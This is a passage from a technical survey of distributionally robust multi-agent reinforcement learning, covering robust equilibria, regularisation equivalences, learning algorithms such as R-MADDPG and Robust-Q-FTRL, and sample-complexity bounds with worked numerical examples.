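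These results concern the worst case over all games, and small games are often manageable. Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent robust problem, and solving it with dynamic programming gives the amount the agent could gain by deviating.

### Robustness as regularisation

McMahan and colleagues also showed that a robust game with state-wise uncertainty is equivalent to an ordinary game with a penalty on the players' policies. Machine learning researchers call such a penalty regularisation and often add one to make training more stable.

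Suppose the row player uses the probabilities $x$, the column player uses $y$, and $R$ is the row player's nominal payoff matrix. The true matrix is $R + E$, where the Frobenius norm of the error $E$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most $\alpha$. The row player's worst-case payoff is

$$\min_{\|E\|_F \le \alpha} x^\top (R+E)\, y = x^\top R y + \min_{\|E\|_F \le \alpha} \sum_{j,k} E_{jk}\, x_j y_k = x^\top R y - \alpha \|x\| \|y\|,$$

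where $\|x\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The last step follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The worst error lowers each payoff in proportion to $x_j y_k$, the probability that the players reach that cell, and the matrix with entries $x_j y_k$ has Frobenius norm $\|x\|\|y\|$.

In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and the row player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 otherwise. If the opponent shows each side half the time, $\|y\|$ is about 0.71 and every strategy of the row player has a nominal payoff of zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is $0.5 \cdot 0.71 \cdot 0.71 = 0.25$ if the row player also shows each side half the time, because nature has to spread its error over all four cells. If the row player always shows heads, nature can concentrate its error on two cells, and the penalty rises to about 0.35.

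The penalty also weakens the row player's response to a small advantage. If the opponent shows heads 55% of the time, a player who is certain of the payoffs should always show heads. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best strategy is to show heads about 72% of the time.

In this example, the penalty multiplies a term for $x$ by a term for $y$, so each player's choice affects the other's penalty. McMahan and colleagues attribute the hardness to such products, because they let a zero-sum game imitate a general-sum one. The Frobenius case therefore lies outside the class they can solve, but this doesn't prove that it is hard.

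The problem becomes tractable if each player's penalty depends only on that player's own strategy. Suppose that each column of $R$, which lists the row player's payoffs against one action of the opponent, can be wrong by up to $\alpha$ in Euclidean norm, independently of the other columns. The row player's worst-case penalty is then $\Omega_1(x) = \alpha\|x\|$, whatever the opponent does. If the column player's penalty $\Omega_2(y)$ likewise depends only on $y$, the row player maximises $x^\top R y - \Omega_1(x)$ and the column player maximises $-x^\top R y - \Omega_2(y)$. Adding $\Omega_2(y)$ to the row player's payoff and $\Omega_1(x)$ to the column player's changes neither player's decisions, because neither controls the term added to its payoff. The payoffs then sum to zero, and known methods solve the game in polynomial time.

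McMahan and colleagues state the same result for games with several steps, but it appears to need a further condition. In these games, the row player can influence which state comes next, and therefore which penalties both players incur. Suppose the four rows of the chicken table are four later states in which neither player has a choice, with the same nominal payoffs and margins. Each penalty is then a constant, which splits trivially between the players, yet the first step is again a game of chicken. This problem does not arise if every payoff in every state has the same margin, because nature then subtracts the same amount everywhere.

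The equivalence also holds in reverse, so some familiar training penalties guarantee robustness to errors in the model. This is clearest for norm penalties, whose strength is the radius of the uncertainty set. When the transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the values of the next states. With a chi-square set, for example, the penalty is a multiple of their standard deviation.

The case is weaker for entropy regularisation, a common method that rewards an agent for randomising. McMahan and colleagues match it to an uncertainty set that changes with the agent's own policy, which is hard to interpret as doubt about the environment. Their formula also seems to have the wrong sign, because it would discourage randomising. At regularisation strength 1, the worst case subtracts 0.69 from the payoffs of an agent that plays two actions equally often, and nothing from those of an agent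 that always plays the same one.

### Learning against a simulated nature

Zhang and colleagues proposed two learning methods in 2020, both for uncertain rewards. The first extends Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated returns and corrects an entry after every step. After the agents take joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ and reach state $s'$, the update is, in outline,

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_i(s,\mathbf a) + \eta\left[\bar r_i(s,\mathbf a) + \gamma \sum_{\mathbf a'} \pi^*(\mathbf a' \mid s')\, Q_i(s',\mathbf a')\right].$$

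Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar r_i$ is the reward that nature selects against agent $i$, and $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium of the one-shot game that the current tables define in $s'$. The learner needs every agent's table and must solve a potentially hard game at each update.

Convergence is also uncertain. A game such as chicken has several equilibria with different payoffs, and a small change in the estimates can switch the learner from one to another. Zhang and colleagues proved convergence only under restrictive conditions, based mostly on those for the Nash-Q method (Hu and Wellman, 2003). Nash-Q requires all the one-shot games that arise during training to have an equilibrium in which either every agent gets its highest possible payoff or no agent loses when others deviate. Chicken has no equilibrium of the first kind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not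 cover robust Markov games in general.

Their second method is an actor-critic algorithm, in which neural networks replace the tables and no step requires solving a game. Each agent has a policy network and a critic. Another network plays nature and outputs a reward for each state and joint action. The critic learns from nature's reward by reducing the error

$$\delta_i = \bar r_i(s,\mathbf a) + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\mathbf a') - Q_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

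The agent adjusts its policy to raise its estimated return, while nature adjusts its network to lower the reward. Nature needs no critic because lowering the reward always lowers the return and does not affect later states. Zhang and colleagues combined this idea with MADDPG and called the result R-MADDPG.

They tested it in small simulated worlds with two to four moving agents. The environment added random noise to the rewards, centred on the true value and cut off at the extremes, and a parameter $\lambda$ set the noise level. They compared it with MADDPG and M3DDPG, which trains each agent to cope with adverse changes in the other agents' behaviour.

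In cooperative navigation, three agents must occupy three landmarks without colliding. Without noise, MADDPG, M3DDPG and R-MADDPG all succeeded almost every time. At high noise levels, MADDPG and M3DDPG struggled to learn, and R-MADDPG succeeded much more often. In keep-away, one agent tries to occupy a target while an adversary tries to stop it. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent on the target against an adversary trained with R-MADDPG.

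| Agent's training | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.2 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Without noise, the robust agent lost more than two thirds of its time on the target. This is the clearest difference in the table, since the 95% confidence intervals for R-MADDPG and MADDPG are far apart at $\lambda = 0$ but overlap slightly at $\lambda = 3$.

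Two other tests gave smaller differences. In one, two agents had to reach a target without revealing it to an adversary. Against an R-MADDPG adversary at noise level $\lambda = 3$, R-MADDPG agents succeeded 73% of the time and MADDPG agents 61%. In the other, at the same noise level, three R-MADDPG predators touched a MADDPG-trained prey 4.6 times per episode and an R-MADDPG-trained prey 3.6 times, though the intervals were wide and overlapped. In this test, the R-MADDPG prey also did better without noise.

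The conference's reviewers were divided on the paper by Zhang and colleagues. One objected to the motivation that agents do not know each other's rewards, because most multi-agent methods already work without that knowledge. The framework instead adds protection against errors in an agent's own reward. Others pointed out that the definition of the game came from earlier work and that the test environments were too simple. The submitted version had no error bars, and one reviewer raised their score after Zhang and colleagues supplied confidence intervals. The meta-reviewer called the paper borderline but recommended acceptance, and asked for clearer credit to earlier work and a more extensive evaluation.

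The experiments used random rewards centred on the true ones. Yet in their reply, which NeurIPS published with the paper, the researchers argued that a robust Markov game is fundamentally different from a game with random rewards, which is an ordinary Markov game. If the noise has the same range for every state and action, as the single parameter $\lambda$ suggests, the worst case subtracts the same constant from every reward and leaves the agents' best choices unchanged. Planning for the worst case then cannot explain the gains.

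One possible explanation is that nature's network smooths out the noise during training. A reviewer noticed that the pseudocode gave this network an additional squared-error term whose weight the paper did not define. The reviewer also proposed training the agents with every reward set to the minimum of its range and then evaluating them in the original environment, a useful test that the main experiments do not include. Those experiments show that R-MADDPG can help agents learn from noisy rewards, but they provide little evidence about errors in the model.

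### Games that never end

Warehouse robots or communication networks may run indefinitely, and their operators may care about the average reward per step rather than a discounted sum. Roch and Wang (2026) studied robust equilibria for this case in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*.

For example, a machine earns 1 per step while working and nothing while broken. It breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, and workers repair it with probability 0.5. Its long-run average reward is therefore $0.5/(0.1+0.5)$, or about 0.83. With a TV radius of 0.05, nature raises the breakdown probability to 0.15 and lowers the repair probability to 0.45, and the average reward falls to 0.75. But if breakdowns are permanent and never happen in the nominal model, any positive radius that lets nature cause them reduces the average reward from 1 to 0.

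Even ordinary average-reward games may have no equilibrium in policies that stay the same over time. Roch and Wang therefore assume that, under every model in the set and every joint policy without randomisation, the agents can eventually get from any state to any other. The machine with repairs meets this condition, and the one with permanent breakdowns does not. For a fixed joint policy $\pi$, agent $i$'s worst-case average reward $g_i$ then satisfies

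$$g_i + V_i(s) = \mathbb E_{\mathbf a \sim \pi(s)}\left[r_i(s,\mathbf a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal U_i(s,\mathbf a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')V_i(s')\right].$$

Here $V_i(s)$ measures the advantage of starting in state $s$ rather than another state. Without a discount factor, applying the equation repeatedly may not shrink errors, so the standard proof for discounted games fails. Roch and Wang proved that the equation still has a solution, unique up to adding a constant to $V_i$, and used this to show that a robust Nash equilibrium exists. They also proved that an equilibrium exists under a weaker condition on which states the agents can reach, provided each agent's optimality equation has a similarly unique solution.

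They offer two algorithms. Robust Nash-Iteration solves a one-shot game in each state at every round, so it faces the same PPAD difficulty, and it converges only under additional assumptions about the game. Robust TD Descent avoids solving these games. It uses a measure of how far the agents' policies fall short of their best responses, which is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The algorithm runs gradient descent on a smoothed version of this measure, updating the values quickly and the policies slowly. However, it may stop at a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be an equilibrium. The computation per round also still grows exponentially with the number of agents unless the game has special structure.

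Roch and Wang also proved that approximate equilibria of the discounted game are approximate equilibria of the average-reward game if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Methods for discounted games can therefore be used for average-reward games, but discounted games are hard to solve too.

### Many agents with linear dynamics

In one special case, adding agents does not make the problem larger. *Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (uz Zaman, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) considers a large population of similar agents that share a cost. Each agent's next state is a linear function of its own state, the population average, the controls and a disturbance. The cost is quadratic in the agents' states and controls. Each agent sees only its own state and the average.

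The disturbance replaces the uncertainty set. It can take any form, including a deliberate attack. The goal is to keep the total cost below $\kappa^2$ times the total squared size of the disturbances and ordinary random noise, so a smaller $\kappa$ means better protection. The problem becomes a zero-sum game between the controllers and the disturbance, with a penalty on the disturbance of $\kappa^2$ times its squared size.

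uz Zaman and colleagues could not give conditions that guarantee a particular $\kappa$ for a finite team, because no agent sees the whole state. They therefore let the number of agents go to infinity, an approach known as mean-field control. Each agent's state then splits into the population average and the agent's deviation from it, and the problem splits into two separate games. A backward calculation, called a Riccati recursion, solves both if $\kappa$ is large enough. The resulting control is a fixed multiple of the deviation plus a fixed multiple of the average at each step.

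A one-step version of the game for the deviation shows how robustness changes the best control. Suppose the deviation $x$ becomes $x + u + w$, where $u$ is the control and $w$ is the disturbance, and the cost is $(x+u+w)^2 + u^2$. Without a disturbance, the best control is $u = -x/2$. If $\kappa^2 = 2$, the worst disturbance maximises $(x+u+w)^2 - 2w^2$. The maximum occurs at $w = x+u$ and equals $2(x+u)^2$, twice the first term of the cost without a disturbance. The best control is then $u = -2x/3$, a stronger correction. If $\kappa^2$ is below 1, the disturbance can raise the penalised cost without limit, and no controller can meet the target.

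The controllers can also learn these multiples without knowing the dynamics. Uz Zaman and colleagues start at the last step, use observed costs to estimate how the multiples should change, and move back one step when they have finished. At each step, the cost is convex in the controllers' multiples and concave in the disturbance's multiples, so with exact slopes the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. The method works because the whole population shares one cost and so faces a single nature. If the agents had separate costs, each would again face its own nature, and the problem would no longer be a two-player zero-sum game.

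## Must the data needed grow exponentially with the number of agents?

Backward induction requires a nominal model, which researchers usually have to estimate from data. The sample complexity is the number of observed transitions sufficient for a given accuracy. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, joint actions in every state. If a learner needs data on every joint action, its sample complexity grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem known as the curse of multiagency.

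Researchers often study this question with a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any state and joint action the learner chooses. The learner therefore doesn't have to reach a state through play to collect data there.

In ordinary Markov games, which have no uncertainty sets, the answer depends on which equilibrium is being learned. Song, Mei and Bai (2022) showed that learning a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game can take exponentially many samples. Learning a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) takes far fewer. With the Q-FTRL algorithm of Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), the number of samples grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is only 50 for ten agents with five actions each. Until recently, nobody knew whether a robust CCE could be learned from as few samples.

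### Sampling every joint action

Shi and colleagues proposed distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI), which first estimates the model and then plans with it. For every step $h$, state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf a$, the algorithm draws $N$ next states from the simulator. The fraction of them that equal $s'$ becomes the estimated probability $\hat P_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf a)$. The algorithm then runs backward induction on this estimated model. In each state, the one-shot game has the payoffs

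$$\hat Q_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a) = r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a) + \mathcal T_{\sigma_i}\big(\hat P_h(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf a),\, \hat V_{i,h+1}\big),$$

where $\mathcal T_\sigma(p,u)$ is the robust backup, the lowest average of the values $u$ under any distribution within total variation (TV) distance $\sigma$ of $p$. DR-NVI solves each game for a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, as the user prefers, and agent $i$'s expected payoff under the solution becomes $\hat V_{i,h}(s)$.

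With high probability, the result is an $\varepsilon$-approximate robust equilibrium if the total number of samples is at least of the order of

$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_{i=1}^{n} A_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad D = \min\left\{H,\ \frac{1}{\min_i \sigma_i}\right\},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $n$ the number of agents, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$, and $\sigma_i$ its TV radius. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, all radii are positive, and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt D$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bound because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. The product of the action counts appears because DR-NVI samples every joint action separately, including those that no sensible agent would play.

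The paper's sampling procedure draws $N$ next states at every step, for a total of $NHS\prod_i A_i$ samples, but its formula for the total omits the factor $H$. Later comparisons, including Wang's, use the bound as the full total.

Shi and colleagues also proved a lower bound. With fewer than about

$$\frac{S H^3 D \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, every learning method fails on some game with probability at least 1/8. The result requires a horizon of at least 12 steps, radii that are not too close to 1 and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. It also assumes that the learner collects its data without adapting its queries to earlier answers.

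The two bounds depend in the same way on the number of states, the horizon, the radii and the accuracy, but the upper bound contains the product of the agents' action counts and the lower bound only the largest count. For ten agents with five actions each, the upper bound is almost two million times the lower one. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) obtains a lower bound of the same form by giving every agent except one a single action. This reduces the game to a single-agent problem, where the product and the maximum are equal, so the bound can't show whether the product is necessary when several agents have more than one action.

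### Why more caution can require less data

The factor $D$ falls as the smallest radius grows, so cautious agents can need less data than ordinary ones. Suppose every agent has a radius of 0.2. Whatever the agents do, nature can move up to a fifth of the probability to the worst state. The choice of joint action can then change the backup by at most 80% of the gap between the best and worst next states. If $d_h$ is the largest possible gap at step $h$, this gives

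$$d_h = 1 + (1-\sigma)\, d_{h+1},$$

since each step adds a reward between 0 and 1. Over ten steps, the gap reaches about 4.5, compared with 10 in an ordinary game, and it can never exceed $1/\sigma = 5$ however long the game lasts. The same number of samples gives a more precise average when the sampled values lie closer together.

In this example, the bound for DR-NVI is half the corresponding bound for an ordinary game with the same sampling scheme. At a radius of 1, nature can send the game anywhere after any joint action, so there is nothing to learn about the transitions. The bound is smaller because agents give less weight to later events, which is not a good reason to choose a large radius. The agent with the smallest radius determines $D$. If one agent has a radius of 0.5 and another a radius of 0.01, a ten-step game has $D = 10$ and there is no reduction in the bound.

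### Why one next state is not enough

Q-FTRL avoids the product of the agents' action counts in ordinary games because each agent can treat the others as part of the environment. The agent tries one of its own actions, the others act according to their current policies, and the simulator returns one next state. On average, the value of that state equals the expected value of the agent's action, so the agent never has to estimate the outcome of each combination of the others' actions.

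Wang shows with a small example why this fails for TV uncertainty sets. An agent with an uncertainty radius of 1/2 can reach two states, worth 0 and 1. The other agents randomise equally between two joint actions. In the nominal model, the first always leads to the state worth 0 and the second to the state worth 1. The robust backup is 0 for the first joint action. For the second it is 1/2, because nature can move half the probability to the state worth 0. The agent's robust payoff is the average of the two backups, 1/4.

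An agent that pools its samples, however, sees each state half the time, and nature can move all of the good state's probability to the bad state. The robust backup of this average distribution is 0. If the agent also had a safe action worth 0.1, pooling would lead it to choose that action, although the original action has a robust payoff of 0.25.

No formula for scoring a single next state solves the problem, because the average score is linear in the transition probabilities and the TV backup is nonlinear. To be right on average after each of the two joint actions, the formula must give the bad state a score of 0 and the good state a score of 1/2. If another joint action leads to each state half the time, the average score is then 1/4, but the correct backup is 0.

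The effect disappears as the radius shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues (2023) used this to avoid the product for very small uncertainty sets. According to Shi, Gai and colleagues, the condition in Ma's work limits each radius to the larger of $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$ and $p_{\min}/H$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability. In a game with 100 states, ten steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a rarest transition of probability 0.01, the limit is 0.001, which is too small to cover most simulator errors that a designer would worry about.

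### Contamination sets

Choosing a different uncertainty set can remove the bend. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses contamination sets, in which nature replaces a fraction $\theta$ of the nominal distribution. The backup $(1-\theta)\sum p\,u + \theta\min u$ is linear in $p$. With $\theta = 1/2$ in Wang's example, the average of the two backups and the backup of the average are both 1/4.

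A single next state is therefore enough again, and Jiao and Li could adapt Q-FTRL directly. Their algorithm works backwards and runs $K$ rounds at each step. In every round, it draws one next state for each agent, each state and each of the agent's own actions, taking the other agents' actions from their current policies. It mixes the resulting backup into a running estimate $Q_i$, and the agent then plays each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\eta Q_i)$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly it favours the better ones. A weighted mixture of the policies from all $K$ rounds becomes the joint policy for that step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate robust CCE with

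$$\frac{SH^3 \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\left\{H, \frac{1}{\theta}\right\}$$

samples. Jiao and Li also proved a lower bound with the largest action count in place of the sum. The sum is at most $n$ times the largest count, so the two bounds nearly match as long as the number of agents stays fixed or grows only logarithmically.

But contamination sets give the agents very little protection. The term $\theta \min u$ is the same for every state and joint action, so it can't affect any choice at that step. The rest is the ordinary backup multiplied by $1-\theta$, so working backwards through the game gives the same equilibria as an ordinary game with a discount factor of $1-\theta$. Contamination therefore only makes the agents less patient, and doesn't lead them to avoid joint actions whose outcomes the simulator may predict wrongly.

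Jiao and Li's algorithm also finds a robust Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with the same number of samples, even though robust zero-sum games are hard to solve in general. The same observation explains this result, because the equivalent discounted game is still zero-sum if both players use the same $\theta$.

### Uncertainty about the average behaviour of others

Shi, Gai and colleagues keep the TV distance but place the uncertainty set elsewhere. Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ while the others follow the joint policy $\pi$. The nominal distribution of the next state, averaged over what the others may do, is

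$$\bar P_h^{\pi}(\cdot \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}} \pi_h(\mathbf a_{-i} \mid s, a_i)\, P^0_h(\cdot \mid s, a_i, \mathbf a_{-i}).$$

The agent considers every distribution within TV distance $\sigma_i$ of this average. Shi, Gai and colleagues call this set a fictitious uncertainty set and prove that robust Nash equilibria exist for it. Under this definition, the correct backup in Wang's example is 0, so pooling the samples gives the right answer.

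Their argument for this model comes from behavioural economics. They report that in experiments with games, people apply caution to the expected outcome over all the other players' possible actions, rather than to each possible action separately. This supports fictitious sets as a description of human players, but it is weaker support for using them with drones or warehouse robots, whose designers want protection against particular errors in a simulator. A better argument for fictitious sets is that they also cover changes in the other agents' behaviour, provided these changes shift the next-state distribution by no more than $\sigma_i$.

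For the same radius and the same independent policies, fictitious sets are at least as pessimistic as standard ones. A standard set lets nature move at most $\sigma_i$ of the probability after each joint action, while a fictitious set applies that limit only to the average over joint actions, so nature can concentrate the change on the joint actions that are best for the agent. The fictitious set also changes whenever another agent changes its policy, even though the environment's dynamics stay the same.

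The learning algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, resembles that of Jiao and Li. The TV backup is still not linear, so one next state per round is too few. In each of $K$ rounds, the algorithm draws $M$ next states for every agent, state and own action, and computes the robust backup of their empirical distribution. Shi, Gai and colleagues need $K$ of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and $M$ of order $H^2D/\varepsilon^2$, which gives a total of

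$$\frac{SH^6 D\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

This was the first bound for robust Markov games to avoid the product of the agents' action counts without requiring tiny uncertainty sets. It scales as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 16.

The guarantee uses a modified CCE. A mediator draws a set of independent policies, one for each agent, and each agent judges the mediator's scheme by its own robust value averaged over the draws. The printed definition seems to let a deviating agent choose its best reply after the draw. Read literally, the definition would require every set of policies the mediator can draw to be a robust Nash equilibrium. It describes a CCE only if the agent must choose its deviation before the draw.

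### One batch for all the agents

Wang's algorithm keeps the standard uncertainty set, a total variation (TV) ball around the nominal distribution for every state and joint action, but the data it needs still doesn't scale with the product of the agents' action counts. To handle the nonlinearity of the worst-case value, it draws each batch of next states from a single joint action. This avoids the averaging across joint actions that caused the problem in the example.

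The algorithm works backwards through the game. At the last step, the next state no longer matters and the rewards are known, so it finds a CCE by linear programming without any samples. (That program has one variable per joint action, but Wang describes a variant that avoids it.) At every earlier step, each agent already has an estimated value $v_i(s')$ for each possible next state. In each state, the agents then play a one-shot game against each other for $K$ rounds. A round goes as follows:

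1. Each agent $i$ has a weight $w_i(b)$ for each of its own actions $b$, all equal at the start. It plays $b$ with probability $x_i(b) = w_i(b)/\sum_{b'} w_i(b')$.
2. The agents draw their actions independently, which gives a joint action $\mathbf a$.
3. The learner asks the simulator for $M$ next states after $\mathbf a$, and for no others. Their frequencies form the empirical distribution $\hat p$.
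4. Each agent computes its own payoff from this shared batch, $\hat g_i = r_i(\mathbf a) + \mathcal T_{\sigma_i}(\hat p, v_i)$.
5. It rescales the payoff to a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1, with a high payoff giving a low loss, and updates the weight of the action it played:

$$w_i(a_i) \leftarrow w_i(a_i)\,\exp\left(-\gamma_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{x_i(a_i)+\gamma_i}\right).$$

The weights of its other actions stay the same. After the last round, the algorithm takes the average of the payoffs $\hat g_i$ as agent $i$'s value for that state and uses it when it moves one step back.

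Adding agents doesn't increase the number of samples per round, because all agents can use the same batch of next states and evaluate them differently. Suppose a batch of four contains state X three times and state Y once. An agent with radius 0.5 that values X at 1 and Y at 0 computes a backup of $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$. Another agent, with radius 0.1 and the opposite values, computes $0.25 - 0.1 = 0.15$.

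The update is EXP3-IX, which Neu (2015) developed for a single learner that sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Dividing by $x_i(a_i)$ compensates for how rarely an agent updates an action it rarely plays. The small number $\gamma_i$ in the denominator softens this correction. Suppose $\gamma_i$ is 0.01 and an agent suffers a loss of 1 from an action it plays with probability 0.01. Without $\gamma_i$, the loss would count as 100, and the action would lose about 63% of its weight in that round. With it, the loss counts as 50, and the action loses about 39%. Including $\gamma_i$ understates the losses of rare actions, so the agents keep trying them.

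The policy for the state is a mixture of what the agents did in all the rounds. To carry it out, a mediator picks one of the $K$ rounds at random and doesn't reveal it. Each agent then draws its action from the probabilities it had in that round. The agents' actions are correlated because they all use the same round. To store the policy, the mediator needs only each agent's probabilities in each round, not a table of joint actions.

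### Why the batches are accurate enough

A batch gives a biased estimate of the robust backup, but Wang shows that the bias is small and doesn't depend on the number of states. The key is to rewrite the backup in terms of the probability of doing better than some threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal T_\sigma(p,u) = \min u + \int_0^{L} \max\big\{\Pr\nolimits_p(u - \min u > \tau) - \sigma,\ 0\big\}\, d\tau,$$

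where $L$ is the gap between the highest and lowest values in $u$. Nature lowers each of these probabilities by $\sigma$, or to zero if it was smaller than that. Estimating one such probability from a batch is like estimating how often a coin lands heads, with an average error of at most $1/(2\sqrt M)$. Integrating over the thresholds gives an average error of at most $L/(2\sqrt M)$ for the whole backup. Estimating all the next-state probabilities accurately would take more samples as the number of states grew, but the backup doesn't need that.

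Suppose a joint action leads to the states worth 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the radius is again 1/2. The true backup is 0, but the estimate averages 0.25 with a batch of one, about 0.09 with a batch of four and about 0.02 with a batch of a hundred. The estimate is too optimistic on average, which is the wrong direction for a cautious agent, so the batch has to be large enough to make the error harmless.

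The proof must also show that no agent could have done much better by playing one fixed action throughout, although an agent never observes the payoffs of actions it did not play. The agents draw their actions independently in each round, so the other agents' draws and the simulator's possible answers determine the payoff each of an agent's actions would have given. The agent's own draw only determines which of these payoffs it observes. In this setting, EXP3-IX guarantees that the agent's average payoff is at most slightly below that of the best fixed action. If this holds for every agent, the mixture of all rounds is an approximate CCE of the one-shot game. The agents can share their samples because the proof treats them one at a time.

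To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$, the algorithm allows an error of $\varepsilon_0 = \varepsilon/(2H)$ at each step. This takes about $A_* D^2/\varepsilon_0^2$ rounds for each state and step, where $A_* = \max_i A_i$, and a batch of about $D^2/\varepsilon_0^2$ samples per round. Multiplying the two and adding up over states and steps gives

$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm in the bound, which also allows a different radius for each agent, including zero. So when a generative model is available, the data required for robust CCEs with standard TV sets need not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The theorem doesn't cover robust Nash equilibria, which include the Nash equilibria of ordinary games, for which exponential growth can be unavoidable.

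### Where the new bound becomes smaller

DR-NVI and Wang's algorithm solve the same problem, so their bounds are directly comparable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wang's is smaller when

$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*} > \frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a horizon of 10, a radius of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.1, $D$ is 5 and the right-hand side is $100 \cdot 125/0.01$, or 1.25 million. If each of $n$ agents has five actions, the left-hand side is $5^{n-1}$. This is 390,625 for nine agents and 1,953,125 for ten, so Wang's bound becomes smaller at ten agents. If DR-NVI's bound really lacks a factor of $H$, Wang's becomes smaller at nine.

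The switch comes later when agents have fewer actions or the accuracy target is stricter. It comes at 22 agents if each has two actions, and at 13 agents if each has five actions and the target accuracy is 0.01.

The table gives the bounds per state for the original settings, with $\theta = 0.2$ for contamination. The methods with contamination and fictitious sets solve different problems from the other two, so a smaller bound for those methods does not mean a better algorithm.

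| Method | Uncertainty set | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | Standard TV | $1.6 \times 10^{9}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{12}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Wang's algorithm | Standard TV | $3.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Robust-Q-FTRL | Fictitious TV | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Jiao and Li's algorithm | Contamination | $1.3 \times 10^{7}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{7}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{7}$ |

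The constants matter a great deal in practice. Wang specifies the exact number of rounds and the batch size, which is enough to calculate how much data the algorithm needs. For ten agents, 100 states and a 95% guarantee, with the other settings unchanged, it needs about $5 \times 10^{16}$ transitions per state. A simulator that produced a million transitions per second would take about 1,500 years to supply them for a single state. So although the theorem establishes how the requirement grows, nobody could run the algorithm with these guarantees on a problem of this size. Shi and colleagues do not give a value for DR-NVI's constant, so the number of agents at which Wang's algorithm would need less data than DR-NVI is unknown.

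### What remains unproved

Nobody has shown whether the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$ is necessary. It comes from multiplying the number of rounds by the batch size, both of which grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If every radius is zero, the backup is linear, a batch of one is enough, and the algorithm needs only about $SA_*H^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For positive radii, Wang shows that the bias of a batch can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt M$, so a sharper analysis of the bias alone would not help. An improvement would need a different estimator or a proof that doesn't bound the bias of each batch separately. Researchers have used unbiased estimators in single-agent robust learning, but these draw a random number of samples, and in one early version the expected number was infinite.

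The lower bound of Shi and colleagues has the same dependence on $S$ and $A_*$ as Wang's upper bound, but it is smaller by a factor of $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is again 1.25 million at the settings above. It also applies only to data collected without adaptive queries, whereas Wang's algorithm chooses each joint action based on earlier results. An adaptive learner might in principle need fewer samples than the lower bound suggests. Proving how close Wang's algorithm is to the best possible would require a lower bound that also covers adaptive queries.

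Wang's analysis also depends on the threshold formula for the TV backup. Whether a similar bound on the batch error holds for Kullback-Leibler or chi-square sets is an open question.

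## Can robust policies be learned without a simulator?

DR-NVI and Wang's algorithm use a simulator that can show what happens in any state after any joint action. Many designers don't have one. Some must learn offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour such as driving logs. Others let the agents learn online, by acting in the environment and observing the results. In both cases, the learner can't directly check what happens in states that were never visited, and those states may matter most in the worst case.

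### Two kinds of doubt about a dataset

An offline learner has two reasons to distrust its estimated model. The dataset may contain too few examples of some joint actions, and the environment where the agents are later used may differ from the one that produced the data. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, guard against both, an approach they call double pessimism. The learner gathers all the models that fit the data well enough into a confidence set $\hat{\mathcal P}$, and then draws an uncertainty set $\mathcal U(P)$ around each of them. A single agent solves

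$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \hat{\mathcal P}}\ \min_{\tilde P \in \mathcal U(P)} V^{\pi,\tilde P}.$$

Suppose one action led to a state worth 10 in 70 of 100 trials and to a state worth 0 in the rest, while another led to the good state in all four of its trials. The plain estimates are 7 and 10, which favor the second action. But at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality lowers the success probabilities to about 0.56 and 0.32, a correction that would shrink with more data. A total variation (TV) radius of 0.1, which more data would not shrink, lowers them again to 0.46 and 0.22. The actions are then worth 4.6 and 2.2, so the agent chooses the first.

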